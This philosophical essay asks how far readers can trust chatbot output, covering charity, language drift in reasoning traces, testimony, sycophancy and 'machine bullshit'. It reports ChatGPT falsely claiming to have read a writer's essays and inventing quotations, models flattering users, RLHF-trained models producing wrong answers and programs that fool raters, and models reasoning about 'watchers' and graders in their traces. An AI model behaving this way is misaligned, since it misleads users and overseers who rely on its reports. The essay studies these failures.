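Charity works well with people partly because their consistency is some evidence that they have had contact with the facts. Someone who really tested a program can answer questions about it without contradicting herself, because her answers all draw on what the program did. If she made the test up, she has to keep her answers consistent herself, and often fails.

Training a model on raters' approval can weaken this connection. Raters can judge coherence just by reading, so they may reward the more coherent account of a test whether or not the test took place. If they do, the model learns to produce coherent accounts directly.

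Suppose, for illustration, that a model's account of a check is coherent 90% of the time when the check happened and 30% of the time when it didn't. A reader who starts with even odds that the check happened should be 75% confident that it did after reading a coherent account. If training raises the two figures to 98% and 95%, she should be only about 51% confident, because coherent accounts are then almost as common when no check happened.

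Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation with ChatGPT that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She had asked it to help choose which of her essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked how it would know which were best, it said it would read them as an editor would. She sent a link, and it called the essay "a stunning piece". She then asked whether it was really reading them, since it hadn't mentioned Madonna or Instagram. It replied, "I am actually reading them—every word," and praised a line about Instagram that she had never written. When she pointed this out, it said it could usually open articles on the website Medium but that Substack was more restricted. According to Stone and Stojnić, it hadn't read the Medium articles either.

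A charitable reader would have misinterpreted almost every reply, because each made sense as the next remark of someone who had tried to read the essays. Calling an essay "stunning" normally expresses the speaker's own judgment and implies that she has read it. The later excuse was specific and accounted for the missing details.

Davidson's principle doesn't imply that we should trust such replies. On his account, we can interpret a speaker only if she is right about most things, but she can still be wrong about nearly everything in one area, such as what she has been doing. ChatGPT was presumably right that agents care about voice and that Substack is a website. Davidson's interpreter also compares what the speaker says with the world, and Guinzburg found out what had happened only when she compared the quotations with her essays. Charity did help her in one respect, because she could catch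 the falsehood only by taking "reading" in its ordinary sense.

### The ELIZA effect

People read too much into programs long before any program was trained on human approval. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning parts of a user's message into questions. He reported that people who played along felt very much as though they were talking with a sympathetic person. In 1995, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used the name "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to credit such programs with more understanding than they have.

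People attribute intentions even to things that don't use language. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recall a classic experiment in which the psychologists Heider and Simmel showed people an animation of moving triangles and circles. Viewers described chases, fights and escapes. One proposed explanation is that people came to detect agents too readily because mistaking a bush for a predator did our ancestors much less harm than mistaking a predator for a bush.

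Culture seems to affect what people attribute to robots. Spatola and colleagues showed participants examples of people interacting with robots and asked how plausible they found interpretations that attributed thoughts, human feelings or a kind of spirit to the robot. East Asian participants with stronger animistic beliefs were more willing to attribute thoughts, but not feelings. Among Western participants, the pattern was reversed. Neither experiment used a chatbot, so they don't show how many chatbot users attribute beliefs to chatbots, or how firmly. But the second suggests that a single score for "seeing it as human" would combine attributions of thoughts and feelings, which can vary separately.

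Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in fluent text, by analogy with seeing a face in a cloud. They suggest that people may do this even when they know they are talking to a program. The way people talk about chatbots may reinforce the habit, because "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" has the grammar of a sentence about a speaker. The analogy is imperfect, because clouds aren't shaped to look like faces, whereas developers train chatbots partly on whether people like the result. We also know that there is no face in the cloud, but whether a language model has anything like beliefs is still disputed. Freire and colleagues accept this, and say that the term doesn't imply that every such attribution is mistaken.

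Cappelen and Dever think the comparison with ELIZA favours chatbots, because the impression of talking to someone soon faded with ELIZA and doesn't fade with current models. Freire and colleagues reply that accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that consistent performance wouldn't show that users' attributions are justified, because better performance might just produce a stronger ELIZA effect. Their reply is fair to the extent that developers have trained models to give this impression. It is weaker when the performance is hard to fake, as when an agent finds a fault in a large program and the repaired program then runs.

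## Whether words keep their ordinary meanings under reinforcement

Readers who interpret a chatbot charitably usually start by assuming that its words have their ordinary English meanings. If training had changed how a model uses "works" or "sure", these readers could easily miss the change, because the sentences would still look like English.

### What would count as a change of meaning

We have reason to say that a word's meaning has changed for a model when the model's uses of it follow a new, regular pattern, and that pattern predicts the model's writing and actions better than the dictionary meaning does. A false sentence is weak evidence of such a change, because careless speakers also say false things while using words in their ordinary senses. An odd sentence is not much stronger evidence, since a model that repeats a word fifty times may mean nothing new by it.

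By this criterion, we can't tell whether "it works" has come to mean "it has no visible bug" just from how often the model says it falsely. If the model withdraws the claim after the code fails a test, the ordinary meaning predicts its behaviour better, even if the claim has often been false.

The test is easier to apply in a small artificial game. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) describes one in which a sender names the properties of an object and a receiver has to reconstruct it. The researchers know the original meaning of each word, so they can chart how the sender uses it after training. The receiver reconstructed some objects correctly even though the messages were wrong by the original dictionary. Wrong words that regularly lead to the right result are hard to explain as mistakes, and suggest that the players have developed a new code.

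On the inheritance view, a word keeps its ordinary meaning under reinforcement only if the model's use of it remains continuous with the community's. On the interpretive view, readers can still interpret a word used in a new way if the new use is regular, but they can no longer rely on their own English to do so. Signalling theories and theories of trained function predict that a word's meaning will change when the rewards favour a different use.

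### What holds words in place

In RLHF, the divergence penalty keeps the model's wording near the reference model's, and raters who read English mark down answers that misuse words. When automatic checks supply the reward, often nobody reads the text for such mistakes. If a program rewards only the final answer to a mathematics problem, the model can write anything in its reasoning trace, the text it produces before answering. A trace that says "plus" wherever it should say "times" still gets the full reward if the final answer is right.

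Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, turn this observation into a theorem. They measure drift by how far the model's probabilities for traces and answers are from those of human language:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

When the reward depends only on the final answer, a model's use of words can drift any distance from their ordinary meanings without lowering its reward. Fine-tuning on examples limits this drift because the model has to keep matching examples from a fixed source.

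They also prove that any cap on drift limits expected reward, and suggest that developers can't keep the most capable models' traces readable without making those models perform worse. This conclusion is too strong, because their measure counts being more accurate than people as drift. Leaving the traces aside, suppose people answer a question correctly 40% of the time. A model that is right 99% of the time has a drift of about 2.1, and one that is right 99.99% of the time has a drift of about 4.9, even if both write ordinary English. The penalty in RLHF averages over the model's own answers rather than people's. If the reference model were right 40% of the time, a model that was always right would have a divergence of only about 0.9.

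Sullivan and Koller reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that kept writing human reasoning but gave correct answers would have to interpret that reasoning in a new way. But the model could instead write correct reasoning in plain English, which people could write but rarely do. Their first theorem is more useful here, though it establishes only that rewards permit drift, as they acknowledge. They also cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the model it started from.

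### Agents whose English drifted

Language drift under reward predates chatbots. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 study by Lewis and others of negotiating agents as an early example. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) treated translation as a game between agents that had already learned to produce natural language. When the reward measured only success at the task, the agents' messages could quickly stop resembling natural language. Combining a constraint that favoured probable sentences with one that tied the messages to images gave the best results.

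When a model is trained on reward, a divergence penalty protects grammar better than it protects the link between words and things. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) reports that a captioning model trained without the penalty produced no grammatical sentences. With the penalty, it produced captions such as "mike is sitting on the tent", which is grammatical, but the researchers mark "on" as the wrong word for the picture.

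These agents talked to each other, so both sides could adapt to a new code, as in Lewis's signalling game. A reasoning trace is similar, because the same model writes it and uses it.

### Mixed languages and harder traces

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 model trained by reinforcement learning without first imitating worked solutions, switched between English and Chinese in its reasoning traces. Sullivan and Koller report that its developers found that discouraging the switching made the traces more readable but lowered performance. They say it is unclear whether the switching counts as drift, since bilingual people do it too. By the test above it doesn't, as long as the Chinese words keep their ordinary Chinese meanings.

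Models still mix languages in their reasoning. *The unintelligibility is ours*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, a 2026 coding model, which reports that about 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context, which again suggests that they kept their meanings, though they were more common when the reasoning had degenerated into loops.

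Sullivan and Koller tested whether training on final answers makes traces harder to follow. They trained each of three small models on mathematics word problems in two ways, by rewarding correct answers and by fine-tuning on worked solutions, with five runs of each. They then cut the traces off at ten points and had three other models predict the answer from each fragment, without the question. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the original model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

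| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| After training on rewards | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| After fine-tuning on solutions | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to other models, rewards minus fine-tuning | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Legibility to runs trained the same way, rewards minus fine-tuning | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

The legibility figures compare versions with similar accuracy, and a negative figure means that rewards made the traces harder to follow. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering, and its traces stayed legible. Llama and Gemma had to learn something new, and their traces became harder to follow, even for other runs of the same model trained on the same rewards. Sullivan and Koller infer that each run drifted in a different direction.

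The experiment is good evidence that rewards can make traces less legible, at least in small models on one set of problems. It is weaker evidence that words changed meaning, because a muddled or very terse trace would also be hard to follow. The fine-tuned runs had all imitated the same solutions, so it isn't surprising that they could follow each other's traces. In one example, a trained Llama model treats the cost of grooming a dog as the cost of the dog. Sullivan and Koller take this as a change in what the model's terms refer to, but it could be a mistake.

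### "Watchers", "illusions" and "Redwood"

In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research published a study of deceptive behaviour that also found strange vocabulary in the traces of OpenAI's models. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* lists "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" among the words that appeared far more often than in ordinary web text. Some unusual terms had fairly stable uses. "Watchers" often meant human overseers, and "fudge" seemed to be associated with breaking rules. Others, such as "illusions" in the phrase "disclaim illusions", varied in meaning from one use to the next.

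"Watchers" regularly refers to overseers, which barely departs from ordinary English. The use of "illusions" clearly does depart from it, but follows no regular pattern, so we can't assign the word a new meaning.

In March 2026, OpenAI followed this up in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which examines successive versions of its reasoning model o3 from before any safety training. The researchers counted how often "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" referred to something outside the test's story, such as whoever might be grading the model. Early versions rarely used these words. Later versions used them more, and more often to refer to something outside the story. The researchers had to read a great many traces to notice the pattern.

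They describe this as a change in what the terms mean, but it may be only a change in what the model was reasoning about. "The boss" refers to someone else after you change jobs, but "boss" still means the same thing. If "scoreboard" always meant roughly "whatever keeps the score", a model that began to reason about its own grading could use the word for its grader without giving it a new meaning.

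"Redwood", from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is a better candidate for a word whose meaning has changed. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was being tested but wrongly attributed the test to other organisations, such as Redwood Research. OpenAI quotes this and comments that the model may or may not have been mistaken, since it seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything related to AI safety or evaluation. To find out, we could check what the model infers from the word. If it reasons from facts about Redwood Research, it has a false belief about the test's origin. If it calls a test "Redwood" while naming another organisation as the sole author, and doesn't treat this as a conflict, "Redwood" has probably become a general word for such tests, as "hoover" became a word for any vacuum cleaner.

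*The unintelligibility is ours* includes a disagreement about whether rewards make a model's words drift from their ordinary meanings by default. One contributor, who worked on the OpenAI research, says that training for capabilities alone had already shifted the meanings of o3's words, but that its long repetitions, such as "disclaim disclaim illusions", came almost entirely from later safety training. Another replies that no other company's models write so strangely, even those more capable than o3, so its vocabulary may be an accident of how OpenAI trained it. The first answers that other companies may have trained their models' reasoning traces to be readable. The second objects that if hidden training can explain every readable trace, no readable trace could count as evidence against the drift theory.

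That objection seems right about what we can learn from finished models. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to train the same large model with and without pressure on its traces.

### Whether the odd words do anything

Researchers can also change a trace and check whether the answer changes. Sullivan and Koller report that Jose (2025) removed the illegible parts of traces and found that performance fell considerably. Sullivan and Koller conclude that the text was legible to the model even if people couldn't read it. But the result shows only that the passages helped, and they could have helped just by giving the model more tokens over which to compute.

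Paraphrasing a reasoning step tests more directly whether its words keep their ordinary meanings. If rewording the step leaves the result unchanged but deleting it makes the result worse, the step probably contributes through its ordinary meaning. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that deleting a step, or replacing it with filler of the same length, generally changed the outcome more than paraphrasing it did. The differences are hard to interpret, though, because traces are repetitive and a model can often recover the answer from other steps.

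*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) suggests a stricter test, in which a second model paraphrases the whole trace after every step or every few steps. If performance did not drop, the model would probably not be relying on a private code. How well current models would do is unclear. Even a pass wouldn't be conclusive, because a model could hide information in the content of its sentences. It might mention a cat for 0 and a dog for 1, and any faithful paraphrase would preserve the message.

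### What happened to "wait"

Kou and colleagues studied how training affects models' use of "wait", a word that reasoning models often write before they reconsider a step. Many people thought reinforcement learning had taught models this habit. In 17 of 18 training runs that started from models without it, "wait" stayed almost absent, although accuracy in the 18 runs rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. One model went from 10.8% to 91.4% on a mathematics test and wrote the word 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models acquired the habit when developers fine-tuned them on other models' reasoning traces. So models mostly inherit the word from text, as we would expect on the inheritance view.

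Rewards could still change how a model used a word it already had. In the open model OLMo-3, one course of reinforcement learning raised the rate of "wait" from 4.9 to 12.4 per thousand tokens. The model also began to write things like "Wait, 2 is 2/1", where there is nothing to reconsider.

To find out what the word signalled, Kou and colleagues gave models the opening steps of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetical error inserted, and recorded whether "wait" or a similar word followed within two sentences. They then calculated

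$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where z converts a proportion into its position on a normal curve. A higher d′ means that the word separates errors from correct steps better. After OLMo-3's training, d′ was higher, but the model also raised the alarm more readily.

These two changes can have opposite effects on how strongly "wait" indicates an error. Suppose the hit rate rises from 40% to 70% and the false-alarm rate from 10% to 20%. Then d′ rises from about 1.0 to 1.4. But "wait" was four times as likely after an error as after a correct step, and is now only 3.5 times as likely, so each occurrence is slightly weaker evidence of an error. This change in what the word indicates doesn't require a change in what it means, just as a nervous colleague who says "wait" more often than she used to is still asking you to stop.

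*Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes a model that reasons in new tokens with no dictionary meaning. After training, a few tokens were very common and most were rare, roughly as with words in a human language. Training can therefore give new symbols a regular use, as signalling theories would predict, but we can't learn what any of the symbols means from their frequencies.

### Whether "I'm sure" matches accuracy

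Drift is easier to measure in confidence words because we can compare them with how often the model is right. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes the usual method. Researchers assign each phrase, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", a value between 0 and 1 and compare it with the accuracy of the answers that contain the phrase. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gets its values from three language models, which rate how confident each phrase sounds on a scale from 0 to 100. This takes little effort, but if training had distorted how those models interpret "probably", their ratings would be distorted too.

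*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reviews studies in which models' expressed confidence depends on the wording of the prompt and can remain too high without further training. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), describes results suggesting that these expressions imitate how people talk in the training text rather than reflect how uncertain the answer is. These findings don't show that "I'm sure" has a new meaning, since people who are sure and wrong a third of the time still mean that they are sure. We would have better evidence of a change if a model treated "I'm sure, and there's a one in three chance I'm wrong" as an unremarkable thing to say.

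To learn whether preference training makes matters worse, we would want to compare how a model uses "likely" before and after it. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) makes a related comparison of base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3, but it adds "possibly" and "certainly" to statements instead of studying the models' own use of such words. Adding "possibly" brought the models' confidence closer to their accuracy, as one would hope. The effect of "certainly" was less predictable in the tuned versions. We learn something from this about how the models respond to the two words, but not how far to trust a chatbot that says it is certain.

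Rewards can also push confidence words towards their ordinary meaning. Suppose a model outputs a probability c that its answer is right and receives a reward of 1 − (c − o)², where o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right 70% of the time receives an average reward of 0.79 if it outputs 70%, but only 0.70 if it outputs 100%. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* trains models with a similar reward. Another method, LACIE, adds a second model as a listener and trains on whether the listener accepts an answer and whether the answer is correct. This is close to Lewis's game, with accepting and rejecting as the receiver's two acts. On both the signalling and functional theories, "I'm sure" would here mean something close to what it means in English, because the training favours that use.

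### Numbers that pass on a preference

Text can also affect a model in ways unrelated to its meaning. Cloud and others called this subliminal learning in a 2025 paper. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. After removing anything that wasn't a number, they fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answered cats.

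Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning is real but fragile. It depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the model's original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. The correction's "rank" limits how complex it can be. A Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also largely vanished when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed from those used in training. At rank 32, removing those instructions cut the figure from 50.4% to 12.9%.

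"Artifact" is an apt word for the effect in the open models that Nief and colleagues tested. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but they trained those models through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose its training method.

Nobody would say that the numbers mean "I love cats", but they nearly satisfy the bare causal account of meaning that Grice attacked, since a state in the teacher leads to the numbers and the numbers lead to a similar state in the student. Stevenson's clause about communication would exclude them, because neither model uses the numbers to communicate anything. The numbers also affect the student by changing its weights during training, which is quite unlike telling it something. At most, they indicate the teacher's preference, which no human reader could detect in them.

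### Changes in public usage

If people pick up new uses of words from chatbots, the dictionary reading will eventually change. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) collects evidence that model-written text is already common. It cites estimates that people used language models on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and that by late that year models had helped write about 14% of the text of United Nations press releases. It also cites a preprint reporting that words typical of chatbots have become more frequent in unscripted speech, and that brief exposure to a chatbot's vocabulary leads people to adopt it.

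As Liapis and Panagopoulos acknowledge, these findings don't yet concern what words mean. Someone who picked up "delve" from a chatbot presumably still uses it with its ordinary meaning. Liapis and Panagopoulos's argument that usage could shift is conceptual. To support it, researchers would have to find a word that people now apply to different things than they used to, and show that the change wouldn't have happened without the models.

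## When answers trained for approval are read as testimony

When a language model writes "I checked the code, and it works," a programmer can understand the sentence but still be mistaken if she treats it as a sign that something checked her code and now believes it works. If a colleague had written it, the same inference would usually be reasonable. We know most things, including when we were born, because other people told us, and philosophers call this kind of evidence testimony.

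### What supports testimony

When a colleague says that the code works, her sincerity means that she believes it, and her competence makes her belief likely to be right. An honest beginner may believe that broken code works, and a dishonest expert may lie about it. The colleague is also accountable to others, who will ask what she ran if the code fails and may not take her word next time, so she has a reason to be careful.

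Philosophers disagree about how much of this a hearer has to know. David Hume held that we believe witnesses because experience has taught us that what they say usually fits the facts. Thomas Reid thought that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe each other, so a hearer can start by trusting a stranger. Reid's view is hard to extend to chatbots because training for approval may not produce the disposition to tell the truth that he saw in people. We can easily apply Hume's view to them, but a chatbot's answer then becomes much like a thermometer reading, which we trust only after comparing enough readings with the weather.

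Competence is the easiest of the three supports to grant to a chatbot, since it requires only a high rate of right answers in some field. Sincerity seems to require beliefs, but someone who doubts that chatbots have any can ask instead that what a model writes agree with whatever inside it tracks the facts.

Accountability is the weakest of the three. Stone and Stojnić mention that references invented by chatbots have ruined prominent court cases. In the best-known case, from 2023, a New York judge fined the lawyers who had filed the references, while ChatGPT faced no penalty. The company behind a chatbot can lose customers or lawsuits, so it has a reason to improve its answers in general. But unlike the colleague, nobody at the company has staked anything on this particular answer.

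### Whether chatbots assert anything

In *AI Assertion*, the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that chatbots don't make assertions, largely because they can't be held accountable. On their account, something that asserts must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it when it gets things wrong. They think a model that has only been pretrained fails the first requirement. Fine-tuning for correctness may give a model's outputs a descriptive function, but they think the model still can't be sanctioned in the relevant way.

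A low reward during training is a little like a sanction, but a rater or a reward model gives it months before the programmer reads the answer. She can't penalize the chatbot in this way herself. She can only click a thumbs-down button, which may or may not affect a later model.

Nobody at the company decided that this reply should say the code works, so the reply may not be the company's assertion in the way that a departure board's text is the railway's. The railway decided which words should appear for which trains, which is why passengers can complain to it when the board is wrong.

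In *Chatting with Bots*, Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne find weighty considerations both for and against saying that chatbots make assertions, and they propose an intermediate category, proto-assertion. They arrive at it by considering how children learn to assert. A toddler who says "dog" has told us something, although we wouldn't hold her to it as we would an adult. Proto-assertion seems a sensible description of what chatbots do, though children normally become fully accountable for what they say, and it isn't obvious that chatbots will.

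The programmer can judge whether a chatbot's answer is good evidence before this debate is settled. If the answer isn't an assertion, nobody has vouched for it, and she has nobody in particular to blame if it is wrong. It might still be excellent evidence, as the departure board would be even if nobody thought of it as asserting anything. Many genuine assertions, such as those of a known liar, are poor evidence.

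### The editor who hadn't read the essays

Amanda Guinzburg consulted ChatGPT about which essays to send to a literary agent. Their conversation shows that a reader can understand every word and still be badly misled. Stone and Stojnić report that ChatGPT retrieved none of the essays.

| What ChatGPT wrote | Was it true? | What a trusting reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| It would judge the essays by reading them | No | It could open her links and would do so |
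| The first essay was "a stunning piece" | It expressed a judgment of an essay that ChatGPT hadn't retrieved | Something had read the essay and admired it |
| It was reading "every word" | No | The earlier praise was based on the text |
| Lines of hers about Madonna and Instagram had stuck with it | No, she hadn't written the lines it quoted | It remembered the essay |
| It could usually read articles on Medium, though Substack was more restricted | It hadn't read her Medium articles | Its praise of those articles could stand |
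| It had left out Madonna and Instagram because it never saw them | It never saw them | It was now giving an honest account of what had happened |

The mistakes in the last column all come from treating ChatGPT as a witness, not from misunderstanding the words. A human editor who quotes a line has normally seen it somewhere, and readers assume the same of ChatGPT.

The last row is the most instructive because the statement is partly true. The confession was no more connected to what had happened than the boasts were, though a reader might believe it because ChatGPT introduced it with a promise of a full and honest response. Guinzburg had just accused ChatGPT of making things up, and people usually write an apology and an explanation after such an accusation.

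In *LLMs* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who publicised the conversation, first calls ChatGPT's statements lies and then takes the word back. He argues that language models confabulate rather than lie, because they have no intentions. He also suggests that a model that could open web links, such as OpenAI's o3, would probably have done much better in this conversation, though it would still invent things elsewhere. That seems right. Opening the page would have helped because the system could then have based its remarks on the essay.

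### Agreeing with the user

ChatGPT's praise of an essay it hadn't opened is an example of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues made the standard early study of sycophancy in 2023, testing five assistants. According to Stone and Stojnić's summary, the assistants gave warmer feedback on work the user cared about, repeated users' mistaken assumptions, and often gave up correct answers when challenged. The challenge in the study was as mild as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

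They also looked for the cause in human comparisons that Anthropic had released. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), raters were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's beliefs, and optimising against models of such preferences sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. So the raters had a mild leaning towards flattery, which training amplified.

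Sycophancy weakens an answer as evidence because the answer then depends partly on what the user has said. Suppose a user is 70% sure that a certain drug is safe with alcohol, and tells a chatbot this when she asks about it. If the chatbot agrees with 95% of users who are right and 60% of users who are wrong, its agreement should raise her confidence only to about 79%. If she instead asks without giving an opinion, and the chatbot then calls about 85% of safe drugs and 15% of unsafe ones "safe", that answer should raise her confidence to about 93%. Disagreement from the sycophantic chatbot is strong evidence, and should lower her confidence to about 23%.

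Later models had the same problem as the ones Sharma and colleagues tested. *Hofstadter-Mobius Loops* cites studies from 2025 in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time, and in which models supported whichever side of a moral conflict users presented. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. People who used ChatGPT before and after that update were using a product with the same name, but its praise was not equally reliable.

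Some evidence suggests that training can reduce sycophancy when developers aim at it. The medical study, by Chen and colleagues, used requests that treated two names for the same drug as if they were different drugs. Fine-tuning on examples of such requests made models refuse more of them, without harming their performance on general tests. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. OpenAI was measuring its own product on its own prompts. The result suggests that the high rates of 2023 and 2025 may not apply to a 2026 model, but a user can't learn from it how often she will get sycophantic answers to her own questions.

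### Raters who approve of wrong answers

Flattery is easy to recognise. Training for approval would be more worrying if it also made wrong answers harder to detect, because the raters who are supposed to correct the model would then reward its mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens, using two kinds of task.

In the first experiment, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the second experiment, a model wrote a program, and ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could write and run tests, and they earned more for being right. The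 researchers knew which answers and programs were correct, so they could check people's judgments of the same model's work before and after RLHF. They trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model made for the task and the other with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots.

| | Increase in approval | People's errors, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
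|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward made for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

The models barely got better at the tasks. In the first row, people judging the trained model's arguments did worse than chance. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't being lazy.

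Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to see through. One began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read and could pass every test a student thought of, whereas the earlier model's usually failed the first one. During training, the researchers had rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, to imitate how people check code.

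Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training behind these results wasn't typical, which would make the results weaker evidence. They examined the code and report major bugs that made the set-up unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

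Despite the criticism, the study still shows that a model can produce text that fools careful readers under time pressure, because people did accept those wrong answers. But it no longer gives much reason to think that ordinary RLHF produces such text, or that the increase would be close to 24 points if it did. Both models were also small, with about seven billion parameters, and had nothing like the training of a 2026 chatbot. A more capable model would presumably give more right answers but also defend its wrong ones better, so it is hard to guess whether the figures would rise or fall.

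Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness instead of one that imitated human approval. These models got better at the tasks, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. If this result holds up, the problem comes from what the reward measures rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### Whether the output is bullshit

Guinzburg's ChatGPT seemed to produce whatever suited the moment, true or not, rather than to hide the truth about her essays. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called human speech like this bullshit. In *On Bullshit* (1986), he contrasted the bullshitter with the liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to steer people away from it. The bullshitter wants to make an impression and doesn't care whether his statements are true, though they may be.

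In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an attempt to mislead people about the speaker's aims. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, because the system is designed to produce text that looks human rather than to get things right. They think it may also be hard bullshit if we can attribute intentions to the system, since it is designed to seem as if it cared about the truth.

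One objection is that only something capable of caring about the truth can be indifferent to it. A cloud that looks like a map of Ireland isn't bullshitting about Ireland. Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu avoid this problem by attributing the bullshit to the intentions of the people who design the system. Marcus's word, "confabulate", also avoids it, but it suggests a patient with a damaged memory.

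A more practical objection is that "indifferent to the truth" describes a measurable relation between what a model writes and the facts. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured it with a simulated shopping assistant. The assistant has a table of the products' features, while the customer sees only the prices and wants a particular feature, such as 5G support in a phone. For the cheapest of three products, the researchers varied whether the table listed the feature as present, listed it as absent, or left the entry blank. They compared small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. These are the results for Llama-3-8b.

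| What the table said | Assistant claimed the feature, before RLHF | Assistant claimed the feature, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three kinds of entry are equally common, a customer who was told before RLHF that the phone had 5G could be 73% confident that the table confirmed it. After RLHF, she could be only 39% confident, barely more than the 33% she would start with. The sentence "it supports 5G" still means that the phone supports 5G, but getting that answer now gives her very little evidence about the phone.

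After RLHF, the assistant seldom said that a feature was missing, but when it did, its answer matched the table 79% of the time, compared with 75% before. This fits the example of the sycophantic chatbot, where disagreement was much more informative than agreement.

Liang and colleagues wanted to know whether RLHF had confused the models about the products or merely loosened the connection between what they represented and what they claimed. They estimated a model's belief p that a statement was true from the probability it gave to that answer in a multiple-choice question, and recorded its explicit claim y as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Their Bullshit Index is

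$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where r is the correlation between the two. A model that always claims what it believes scores close to 0, and so does one that systematically claims the opposite, since Frankfurt's liar also keeps track of the truth. A model whose claims have nothing to do with its beliefs scores 1. For example, suppose a model gives half of the statements a probability of 0.9 and the rest 0.1. If it claims that all the likely ones are true and 60% of the unlikely ones too, r is 0.5 and so is the index. RLHF raised the models' index by 0.285, and Liang and colleagues conclude that the models hadn't so much lost track of the truth as stopped reporting it.

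That conclusion relies on treating a multiple-choice answer as the model's real belief, when it is only another output, one that RLHF affected less. A low score also doesn't guarantee that the user gets accurate answers. The chatbot whose rater couldn't see hidden bugs might sincerely report its own estimate every time and still mislead the user, if that estimate covered only visible bugs.

The experiment is still evidence against the claim that all chatbot output is bullshit. Before RLHF, the same model's claims matched the table fairly well, and they stopped matching it because the developers rewarded something else. Indifference to the truth seems to come in degrees and to depend on training.

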